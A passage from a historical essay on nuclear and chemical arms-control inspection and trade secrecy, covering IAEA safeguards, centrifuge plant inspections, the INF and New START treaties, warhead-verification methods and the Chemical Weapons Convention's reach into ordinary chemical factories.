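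Paragraph 5 keeps the older duty to protect secrets and makes it more specific. The IAEA may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except that it may give specific information to its governing Board and to staff who need it for their work, and then only as far as its duties require. It needs the consent of the states concerned even to publish a summary of the material under safeguards.

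The state also has a say in who inspects it. The director general must propose each inspector by name, with nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. It can reject a person without giving a reason, or withdraw its consent later, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. West Germany could therefore keep out a Soviet inspector. If a state refuses so many candidates that inspections suffer, the director general can take the matter to the Board. These rules partly meet the sovereignty objection, because the state can turn down particular foreign inspectors, though it cannot keep refusing all of them indefinitely.

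Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs about a plant's design. If a state considers a drawing especially sensitive, inspectors must read it on the state's premises. This keeps the drawing out of the files in Vienna, where a leak could expose the secrets of many countries at once. The state must keep the drawing available in case inspectors need to see it again.

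The tightest limit is on movement inside the plant. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records. Under paragraph 116, these points must together yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. A state can also ask the IAEA to treat a commercially sensitive process step as a closed box, with a separate account for the material that enters and leaves it. This resembles the gate inspection in the invented missile example, except that the parties choose the gates for each plant.

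The rules also limit inspectors' time. Routine inspection of a reactor may take at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a factory handling only low-enriched uranium, the ceiling is 100 days plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched material. A factory that ships 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3% a year counts as 100,000 × 0.03² = 90 effective kilograms, so inspectors may spend up to 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 136 days there. They normally give such a factory a week's notice, and give 24 hours' notice to plants with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5%. The IAEA may make some routine visits unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors. Inspectors can use their own measuring instruments but may not operate the plant or direct its staff.

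### Inside the cascade hall

These rules suited plants in which material passes from one process to the next. A centrifuge plant was harder to inspect. It feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into fast-spinning rotors, where the heavier molecules move towards the wall. Each machine separates the gas only slightly, so engineers connect thousands of them in cascades. The plants that the IAEA inspected made fuel enriched to at most 5%, but the same machines could make uranium for bombs if operators changed the pipe connections or passed the gas through repeatedly. Inspectors watching the strategic points outside might see no sign of this.

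But a trained visitor could learn a good deal from looking at the machines. The casing limits the length and width of the rotor, and the electrical supply can reveal how fast it turns. A rotor 15 centimetres across that turns 1,000 times a second has a wall speed of π × 0.15 × 1,000, or about 471 metres a second. In theory, a centrifuge's maximum separating capacity is proportional to its length and to the fourth power of its wall speed, so a competitor could use these figures to estimate how good the machine is. If the plant's total output is public, a visitor who counts the machines can also work out the average output of each.

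The information was dangerous as well as valuable. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project, took designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs. Khan had access to the documents as an employee, and no IAEA inspector is publicly known to have leaked information on that scale. Plant owners could still argue that each additional visitor added to the danger, and that it would be absurd if inspections meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons spread the means of making them.

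IAEA inspectors asked to enter an enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, run by the British, German and Dutch consortium Urenco, and the operators refused. "All hell breaks loose," a former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. He says inspectors could not give assurance from outside that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further. The IAEA had no experience of safeguarding enrichment plants at the time. Disputes over access delayed a common approach to safeguarding them for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017).

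The Hexapartite project began in November 1980. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia and the three Urenco states, along with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom. By late 1981, Walker reports, British and German officials feared that their Dutch partners would settle terms for Almelo alone, against their wishes.

In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, an American contribution to the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. Inspectors would learn most of what they needed to know on the floor of the cascade hall, but a visit there could also expose the most technology. Gordon and colleagues narrowed 290 combinations of instrument, location and purpose to ten candidate strategies. In one, inspectors carried detectors around the floor every week or month. In others, detectors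 looked through openings in the wall or hung from the overhead cranes, monitored by cameras. They rejected having plant staff carry a video camera to places the inspectors chose, because staff could mislead inspectors about the camera's location.

By March 1983 the participants had settled on what they called limited-frequency unannounced access. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the figures for plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. The table also includes the notice that the model agreement normally requires for low-enrichment plants.

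| | Outside the cascade hall | Inside the cascade hall |
|---|---|---|
| **Main purpose** | Check the declared uranium | Check that the plant makes no highly enriched uranium |
| **Visits a year** | 12–15 | 4–12 |
| **Notice** | Normally one week | Entry within two hours of a request |

Inspectors could ask to enter the hall during a scheduled visit or arrive unannounced. Two hours gave the operator time to put tools and open machines out of sight, but very little time to restore the pipes, which the IAEA had listed as a way to hide illegal production before an inspection. The IAEA had also considered keeping inspectors out and surrounding the hall with seals and cameras, but thought this would be complex, costly and intrusive in its own way.

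Inside, the inspectors would get little technical data. *Gamma techniques for IAEA [International Atomic Energy Agency] safeguards* describes the agreed method as a "go/no-go" measurement. In *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology*, Swindle (1985) explains that a detector reads gamma rays from the gas in a cascade's main pipes and determines whether enrichment is above 20%, the line between low and high enrichment. This was an early method similar to the information barrier. *Gamma techniques* adds that the arrangement should apply equally to all technology holders, which answered the old complaint about exemptions. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that the participants considered the arrangement the best solution for commercial plants.

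If a plant makes bomb material for 30 days in a year, and any visit in that time would expose it, four random visits a year have a 29% chance of catching it and twelve have a 64% chance. A cheat needs less time at a larger plant. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculate that an eighth of a 4,000-tonne plant, suitably rearranged, could produce 17 "significant quantities" in a month, each roughly enough for one bomb.

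The Hexapartite participants also did not address the possibility that an operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the ordinary level for fuel, and remove it without recording it. The pipe detector would not reveal this because no highly enriched uranium is produced. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that inspectors visited some plants 17 to 21 times a year without any ability to detect it. The IAEA had begun to address the problem in earnest only in April 2005.

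### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The most serious drawback of the 1972 rules became clear outside the enrichment industry. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactors and fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq had been separating uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

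Trade secrecy was only part of the reason for this failure. The IAEA could already carry out "special inspections" if it found a state's information inadequate, but it had little intelligence of its own about where to look. Under the model agreement, inspectors also get this additional access only "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the Board can demand action that it considers essential and urgent, but it has no inspectors who can enter by force. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced that it would leave the treaty.

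In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that does so reports much more, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They may take dust samples, which can reveal highly enriched uranium without anyone studying the machines. Outside these sites, they can visit other locations the state has declared and can ask to take samples at undeclared ones. An inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, so a state can no longer block an appointment by failing to reply.

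The protocol's drafters kept the protection for industry. A state may ask for managed access to guard commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons. Negotiators had already written this method into the chemical weapons treaty for use in chemical plants. But managed access must not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that nothing illegal is going on at the site. The preamble of Britain's protocol, published by the UK Government (2024), adds "technological" secrets to the commercial and industrial ones named in 1972. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places while leaving the host some control over what they see. It is voluntary, and Brazil has not signed it.

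### The screens at Resende

Brazil tested these limits in 2004 at a new enrichment plant in Resende. The Brazilian navy had developed the plant's centrifuges, and officials said their magnetic bearings, which reduce friction, were better than those of foreign competitors. Brazil put panels around the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them, but offered to let them measure the uranium going in and coming out. The IAEA wanted to see more of the equipment because unseen pipes could carry uranium around the measuring points.

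An IAEA team visited in October, and the two sides agreed in principle in November. Brazil would make the panels smaller so that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. Inspectors could then check the cascade's connections, which an operator would have to change to make bomb material, without studying the bearings or rotors. Brazil had first proposed narrower access and then widened it, as one would expect from a government with a real secret to protect.

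The critics were not satisfied. Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin argued in *Science* that October that the plant would let Brazil make enough enriched uranium for several bombs a year if it ever decided to build them. They also suggested that the panels might be hiding a design that came from Urenco. Others worried that Iran, then under pressure to stop its own enrichment, could ask for the same panels. Brazil replied that its constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activity, and Secretary of State Colin Powell said the United States did not suspect Brazil of wanting a bomb.

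Palmer and Milhollin's point about capacity is the stronger one, though no inspection can show what a future government will do. The secrecy makes the risk harder to measure because inspectors who cannot see the machines have more difficulty judging the plant's capacity, and therefore how much undeclared uranium it could enrich. Without the Additional Protocol, they also had no routine right to visit the workshops where Brazil made its centrifuges and check whether it was building more than it had installed.

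## Soviet acceptance and American second thoughts, 1985–2026

When the enrichment firms settled the terms for inspecting their cascade halls in 1983, the Soviet Union still barred foreign inspectors from almost all of its military sites. By 1988, American inspectors were living outside the gate of a Soviet missile plant. The change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in March 1985, and scientists were the first to benefit.

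In late May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave Karkaralinsk as the site of the first and quoted a leading Soviet scientist as saying that the project was meant to convince skeptics that instruments inside the country could verify a test ban. Khrushchev had offered only sealed, unmanned boxes in 1962, but now American seismologists would run the equipment with Soviet colleagues. The stations put few secrets at risk at first, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. The American government was also not a party to the agreement, so Moscow could have sent the scientists home without breaking a treaty.

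In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe 42 days ahead. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, another signatory could send four officers to inspect such an exercise, and the host could not refuse. A state could inspect any one country outside its own alliance only once a year. Signatories carried out five inspections in 1987, and the only American one took place near Minsk, in the Soviet Union.

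By accepting on-site inspection at Stockholm, Moscow gave up much of its sovereignty objection but kept most of its secrecy. Inspectors could check whether an exercise was what the host had announced, but the host could still close sensitive points and military installations to them. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze nonetheless called the acceptance a "historical threshold", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*.

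### Why Moscow gave way

The Soviet armed forces had their own reasons for wanting a missile deal. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces them to studies by a General Staff think-tank in 1968 and 1972. Soviet doctrine expected armies to advance 150 kilometres a day in a European war. The studies found that armies could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. A nuclear war would therefore cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. From late 1983 the United States also stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Gorbachev called "a gun pressed to our temple".

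Officers under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, secretly drafted a plan in 1985 to abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev published it in January 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton think Akhromeyev meant to remove the Western missiles while keeping Soviet superiority on the ground. This explains why the military could support a missile treaty, but a treaty also required admitting inspectors, which the officers had not asked for.

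Gorbachev also had an economic motive, because he thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the country could not revive unless it was freed from the arms race. Scrapping the missiles covered by the INF Treaty saved little, however, because they were already built. Gorbachev hoped to save more through later steps, above all a treaty to halve long-range nuclear forces.

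Chernobyl is the weakest of the usual explanations for the decision itself, because Gorbachev's January statement had already accepted on-site inspection in principle when the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The government's slow admission of the accident embarrassed him and strengthened his case for openness. The accident may have helped him overcome resistance in the months before Stockholm.

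Soviet generals had understood the problem of nuclear war by the mid-1970s, and the economy had been in difficulty for years, yet Moscow kept refusing inspectors. The leadership changed in 1985, and the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had a political use for inspection. In a memorandum of 25 February 1987, summarised in National Security Archive (2019), his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the European missiles from the dispute over American missile defences. Yakovlev's argument was mainly about American politics. He wrote that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened President Reagan and that only a major initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan's term ended. The Politburo agreed the next day.

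The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a staff paper for the Senate committee considering the treaty, offers a simpler explanation that credits American persistence and NATO solidarity. The Pershing missiles did give Moscow a reason to negotiate, but American persistence does not explain why Gorbachev then offered more inspection than Washington wanted.

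### The American offer and its withdrawal

The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The most important Soviet one was the truck-mounted SS-20, which carried three warheads. On 12 March 1987, when the draft treaty still allowed each side 100 warheads, the United States presented its inspection plan. It wanted inspectors stationed permanently at missile plants and depots, and short-notice visits to any site where it suspected hidden missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* cited an unnamed official who said that refusing such a visit would violate the treaty.

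All this would apply to both countries. According to the same article, officials said privately that about 200 Soviet inspectors would be assigned to between six and 14 American facilities. Secretary of State George Shultz said that verification was easy to talk about, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". Richard Perle of the Pentagon was untroubled. He said the United States had more to learn because the Soviet Union was the more closed society, and that no one would give the inspectors blueprints.

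When Shultz raised verification in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered a regime that went further than the American one. The Soviet acceptance of inspection at "any time and place" surprised the Americans, according to the National Security Archive. Some officials in Washington may have proposed these terms because they expected a refusal, but a Pentagon expert had insisted in March that the department was not afraid of a Soviet yes. The published record does not settle what the others thought.

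In July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles. On 25 August the United States dropped its demand for permanent inspection teams at missile plants and asked for a much narrower right to visit suspected sites. The treaty signed in December included no right to visit undeclared sites.

The official reason for trimming the verification plan was that a total ban is easier to check than a limit. State Department officials explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that nobody need count missiles leaving a factory if the factory may not make any. The argument is good for factories, because a single missile proves a violation under a ban, while under a limit of 100 warheads an inspector who saw one would still have to determine whether it exceeded the limit. The argument is less convincing for suspected sites, because a ban doesn't help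 inspectors find a missile in a warehouse they may not enter.

Other officials gave the same newspaper a different reason, saying the change removed provisions that Moscow could have used to spy at unrelated Western facilities. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the Soviets might use inspection to acquire American technology. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's paper states that the government weighed Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" against the value of inspecting suspected sites, and settled for less than "anywhere, anytime".

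American plants faced much the same risk as the German reactor makers had in 1967. General Dynamics ran Air Force Plant 19, a large site in San Diego where only a few buildings made cruise-missile launchers. An unnamed Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times, in *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*, that he expected every building there to be open to inspection. Experts quoted in the article worried about stealth technology, radar and computer data, and about ordinary industrial knowledge, such as how to lay out an efficient factory.

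Private ownership also created a legal problem for Washington that Moscow did not have. The American government could order its own bases to admit inspectors, but the Constitution restricts searches of private premises. A treaty that named a few plants in advance gave the government time to arrange access with their owners. A treaty that covered any building in the country would have required it to demand that owners who had never worked on missiles let Soviet inspectors in.

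America's allies had sovereignty concerns of their own, because Soviet officers would be inspecting bases in five countries that had not signed the treaty. West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium hosted American missiles, and the Netherlands had a base for them but no missiles yet. The United States concluded a separate agreement with the five governments, and each government also exchanged notes with Moscow permitting inspections on its territory. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which hosted Soviet missiles, exchanged similar notes with Washington.

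Soviet negotiators at first resisted short-notice inspections, saying that the host needed time for transport and preparation. They also thought inspectors should count the missiles the host showed them, while the Americans wanted to look into any structure large enough to hide one. The Soviets gave way on both points. By December, Akhromeyev was offering to let inspectors count the bombs on each heavy bomber under the next treaty, but the American negotiator Paul Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that."

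The American retreat fits Coe and Vaynman's account of secrecy well. The United States wanted the same treaty in August as in March and suspected the Soviet Union of cheating just as much. The changes were that a total ban required less access and that Soviet acceptance had made the exposure of American plants a real prospect rather than just part of a negotiating position.

### Five kinds of inspection

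Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side first declared its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors then made baseline visits to check the declared numbers, elimination visits to watch the destruction of the missiles, and close-out visits to confirm that a site had stopped its missile work. They could also return to declared sites at short notice, even after the missiles had gone. Each side kept a permanent team at the gate of one plant, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna, Utah.

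For a short-notice inspection, a team of up to ten landed at an agreed airport without having named its destination. General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspections, described the next steps in an interview reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The team announced the site within 24 hours of landing. The host then had no more than nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours. Inspectors were always escorted and could enter any structure on the site that might hold a treaty item.

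Inspectors used measured dimensions to judge whether a space was large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. During the baseline period, one American team visited six Soviet elimination sites and measured a randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of equipment of each type. A Soviet team did the same with American weapons. If the smallest item the treaty covered was, say, eight metres long, inspectors would have no reason to open a five-metre crate, and the host country would not have to reveal or explain what was inside.

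*INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that carried out the American side of the inspections, counts the visits up to June 1994.

| Visit | American inspections | Soviet or Russian inspections |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 117 | 34 |
| **Elimination** | 137 | 109 |
| **Close-out** | 100 | 27 |
| **Short notice** | 105 | 105 |

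The Soviet Union had far more sites, which explains most of the difference. Short-notice visits were equal because the treaty gave each side the same quota: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 for each side. These quotas were much larger than the three or seven inspections over which Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree. Inspections had also become routine, with an agreed procedure, and no longer implied an accusation.

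The Soviet side had about 130 declared sites, so 20 random visits a year gave inspectors a 15% chance of reaching any particular one. They had no chance of finding a missile at an undeclared site. The inspections helped mainly by making the declared network useless for cheating. A violator would have needed separate stores, workshops and crews, all hidden from satellites and spies.

### An SS-20 inside an SS-25

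Permanent teams at the gates were an American idea that Washington gave up in August and Moscow revived in October. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a single-warhead intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stages of the two missiles looked alike, though they were not interchangeable, and an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the Americans had to be sure that nobody was sneaking an SS-20 out inside a slightly larger SS-25.

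Moscow therefore offered to let the United States monitor the plant permanently. In exchange, the Soviets could monitor the Hercules plant at Magna, which had made stages for the Pershing II and was now making them for other missiles. Up to 30 inspectors could live at each site and watch the exit around the clock. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, could image the inside of every missile canister, and could have eight canisters a year opened at one end to measure the stages. They had no right to tour the assembly halls. This arrangement is close to the gate check in the invented missile example.

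The Soviet Union could still have hidden SS-20s among the SS-25s already at their bases. To guard against this, the treaty let the United States ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the sliding roofs of the garages at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles so that American satellites could photograph them.

Inspectors used neutron detectors at former SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s. Plutonium emits neutrons, and the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. The two sides took reference measurements on real missiles in 1989, so inspectors could compare readings along a closed canister with those expected from an SS-25. This let them identify the missile while learning very little about its warhead.

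The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which the Americans had ready only in early 1990, caused more trouble. That March, Soviet officials moved several missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors X-ray them. The Soviets said the two sides had not settled all the procedures, and they were concerned about how much of the SS-25's interior the images would show. Washington considered the removals a violation, since the treaty gave it the right to image every canister. The two sides then worked out the procedures, and imaging resumed.

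The SS-25 was legal and one of the newest Soviet missiles, so Moscow had a legitimate reason to limit the pictures. But for those few canisters, the Americans had only Soviet assurances. In 1987 the negotiators had agreed that inspectors could take an image, but they left too much about how detailed it could be and how it would be handled to be settled later. Missiles kept coming off the line, so the plant could not wait for the negotiators to finish.

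### What the inspectors found and what they leaked

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Baseline teams had already recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other treaty items. Inspectors found many small discrepancies but no hidden Soviet force of SS-20s.

The biggest surprise came from the Soviet declarations. American agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 30 launchers for one type of shorter-range missile, but Moscow declared 82 operational ones. Inspectors were useful because they could check this figure, but they had not discovered it. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it owned SS-23s, a banned type that Moscow had supplied before the treaty. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that several Warsaw Pact countries had such missiles, and that the treaty covered only those belonging to the two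 superpowers. American inspectors therefore had no right to look for the others.

Both governments expected espionage. The *Los Angeles Times* article on the spy door repeats a Soviet defector's story that officials visiting American aircraft plants had worn adhesive on their soles to collect metal filings, so that analysts could identify the alloys. It also reports that the Soviets repaved roads, painted walls and brushed the ground before foreign inspectors visited a chemical weapons depot at Shikhany. An American official thought this was a precaution against sampling. The American inspection agency had a deputy director for counterintelligence, chosen by the FBI. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance*, its inspectors were also to gather military and industrial intelligence during their visits.

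Before the first Soviet teams arrived in July 1988, the United States rejected eight proposed inspectors as suspected spies. Seven would have lived at Magna. One official, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies*, said the Soviets had agents and listening equipment on both coasts but none in "middle America". Others feared that an engineer could buy parts at a local electronics shop and build a listening device in his private quarters, which American guards could not enter. As with IAEA inspectors, the host didn't have to give a reason for most rejections. The Soviets rejected no Americans and apparently did not complain about the eight rejections, though they grumbled about the baggage searches.

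No serious loss of secrets through an INF inspector has become public. This is only limited evidence that none occurred, since successful spying is not reported and a service that catches a spy may keep quiet. It does count against the fear that inspection would immediately strip American industry of its advantages. Escorts, size limits and a post outside the fence had left the inspectors little to steal. The experience of Votkinsk and Magna is also a poor guide to visits to undeclared plants, because Washington had made sure there would be none.

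Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty prohibited. Russia displayed a missile canister in January 2019, but the United States dismissed the display because a missile's appearance does not establish its range. The United States left the treaty that August. Inspections might not have settled the dispute even if the rights had still been in force, because the 1987 rules would have taken inspectors to former INF sites.

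### Checking a warhead without seeing it

The INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles but not of their nuclear warheads. The owner removed the nuclear device and the guidance equipment before a missile went to the elimination site. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's paper gives "serious verification difficulties" as one reason for this exclusion. A warhead's shape, mass and composition are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and they could help others build a bomb. But an inspector shown only a sealed drum labelled "warhead" cannot tell whether it contains one.

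In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning anything secret. They worked on a device that would measure the radiation from a closed container and check a few agreed properties: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of weapons quality, and whether there was more than a stated minimum. A computer inside the device would process the exact figures, but inspectors would see only a green or red light for each property. This is a full information barrier. The enrichment inspectors' "go/no-go" measurement had used the same idea for a much less sensitive quantity.

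It is hard to build a box that both sides trust. The host must be certain that it does not record or transmit the secret measurements, so the host wants to build it, or at least to keep it after use. The inspectors then have to worry that the host has built it to show green whatever it measures. Engineers proposed using simple parts and making spare copies, so that the inspectors could choose one at random and take it apart. The partners demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement before the project ended in 2002, but neither government ever submitted weapon material under it.

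Even a perfect device of this kind would show only that a container held a certain amount of the right plutonium. A state could pass the test with a lump of that plutonium and keep the warhead. The alternative is to compare each declared item with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. This comparison is more convincing, but an ordinary measurement records the template's radiation pattern, which is secret and which somebody has to store.

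Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In their scheme, a beam of neutrons passes through the item to detectors on the far side. Thick or heavy parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a kind of shadow picture. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the template's picture. If the item matches the template, the beam adds the missing counts, and all the detectors end on the same number.

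This invented example uses three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000. The altered item is missing some of the heavy metal in front of detector B, so more neutrons get through.

| Detector | Secret starting count | Added by template | Total | Added by altered item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| B | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,150 |
| C | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

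The inspector never sees the starting counts. A genuine item gives 1,000 three times, which the inspector knew beforehand. Counts typically vary by chance by about √1,000, or 32, so a reading of 1,150, which is too high by nearly five times that amount, reveals the altered item. The host must make the starting counts vary by chance in the same way. If it loaded exactly 400 into detector A every time, all the variation in the totals would come from the beam, and an inspector with enough readings could work out that the beam had added about 600.

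A dishonest host might load detector B with 500, so that the altered item also reached 1,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set to use on the template and which on the declared item. If the doctored set goes to the template, detector B shows 500 + 350 = 850 and exposes the fraud. The host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten rounds with fresh detectors.

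The secret never enters a computer that the inspectors would have to trust or that could leak it. But a failed test reveals where and by how much the item differs from the template, so an honest host that places a real warhead slightly askew could give away part of its design. The method also fails if the host passes off a fake as the reference warhead, because every identical fake will then match it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested their scheme by computer simulation. In 2016 a related group demonstrated the principle on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it on warheads.

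### New START and the end of inspection

The treaties that followed used simpler methods. START, signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers and kept American inspectors at Votkinsk until December 2009. Russia, which by then had no equivalent post in the United States, would not continue the arrangement in New START. That treaty took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year.

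At a missile base, New START inspectors picked one missile, and the host showed them its front end with the warheads covered to hide their design. The inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said that one was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. This solved the warhead-counting problem that Dewey had described in 1987. The inspectors did not have to establish that each object was a real warhead, because a state had nothing to gain by declaring too many.

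The two sides carried out 328 inspections under New START before the COVID-19 pandemic halted them in March 2020. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions, closed airspace and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from travelling, which gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still come, and in January 2023 it found Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing access.

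On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His main complaint was that the United States and NATO openly sought Russia's strategic defeat while expecting to inspect its sites as if nothing had happened. He also complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and then asking to inspect them. Goldschmidt had explained Soviet secrecy by a similar concern about targets, but Washington had long known where these bases were, so a visit would have added little to an attack. Russia said that it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits. The United States later withheld its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

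Russia refused mainly because it no longer thought the wider relationship justified the inspections, and better inspection methods would not have persuaded it. It had accepted the same covers, counts and quotas for nine years before the pandemic. Weisiger's doubts about the importance of verification are therefore stronger here than in the 1970s.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back the inspectors. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty right either country had to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. President Trump declined to prolong the treaty and called for negotiations on a new one.

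## The chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1984–2026

The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty right to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces, but both still admit international inspectors to their chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons. To check that nobody is making them, inspectors visit private firms that produce ingredients for paints, pesticides and plastics. The INF Treaty had let Soviet inspectors watch the gate of one American plant, whereas the convention required about 2,000 American companies to file reports and made many of them subject to inspection.

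### Why the ban reaches ordinary factories

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which few plants can produce, but a state can make chemical weapons with ordinary commercial equipment, and nearly all the ingredients have civilian uses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for the American Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink. A chemist can turn it in a single step into mustard agent, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs, and satellite images would not show whether a factory was doing so.

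The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. This rule, the "general-purpose criterion", covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But it also means that inspectors must judge what a firm is doing with a legal substance, which they can't do without entering the plant.

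Chemists published the basic methods for making most bulk chemicals long ago. A firm earns its margin through small refinements, such as a catalyst that wastes less material, a different order for adding chemicals to a reactor, or a slight change of pressure at one stage. The Office of Technology Assessment lists the ways a visitor could learn these. Labels on drums can identify suppliers and the purity of the raw materials. Dials show temperature and pressure. An engineer who sees the pipes and has a diagram of them can work out how fast material flows through the plant. Residue from a valve may contain traces of other products made in the same equipment. Company records can reveal customers, costs and yields.

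Patents offer only limited protection for such refinements. Many refinements are too small to qualify, and a patent has to describe the invention, which can help a rival design a similar process. Firms often rely on secrecy instead. They had large investments to protect, since a new pesticide took about ten years and $25 million to develop, and a new drug about 12 years and $194 million.

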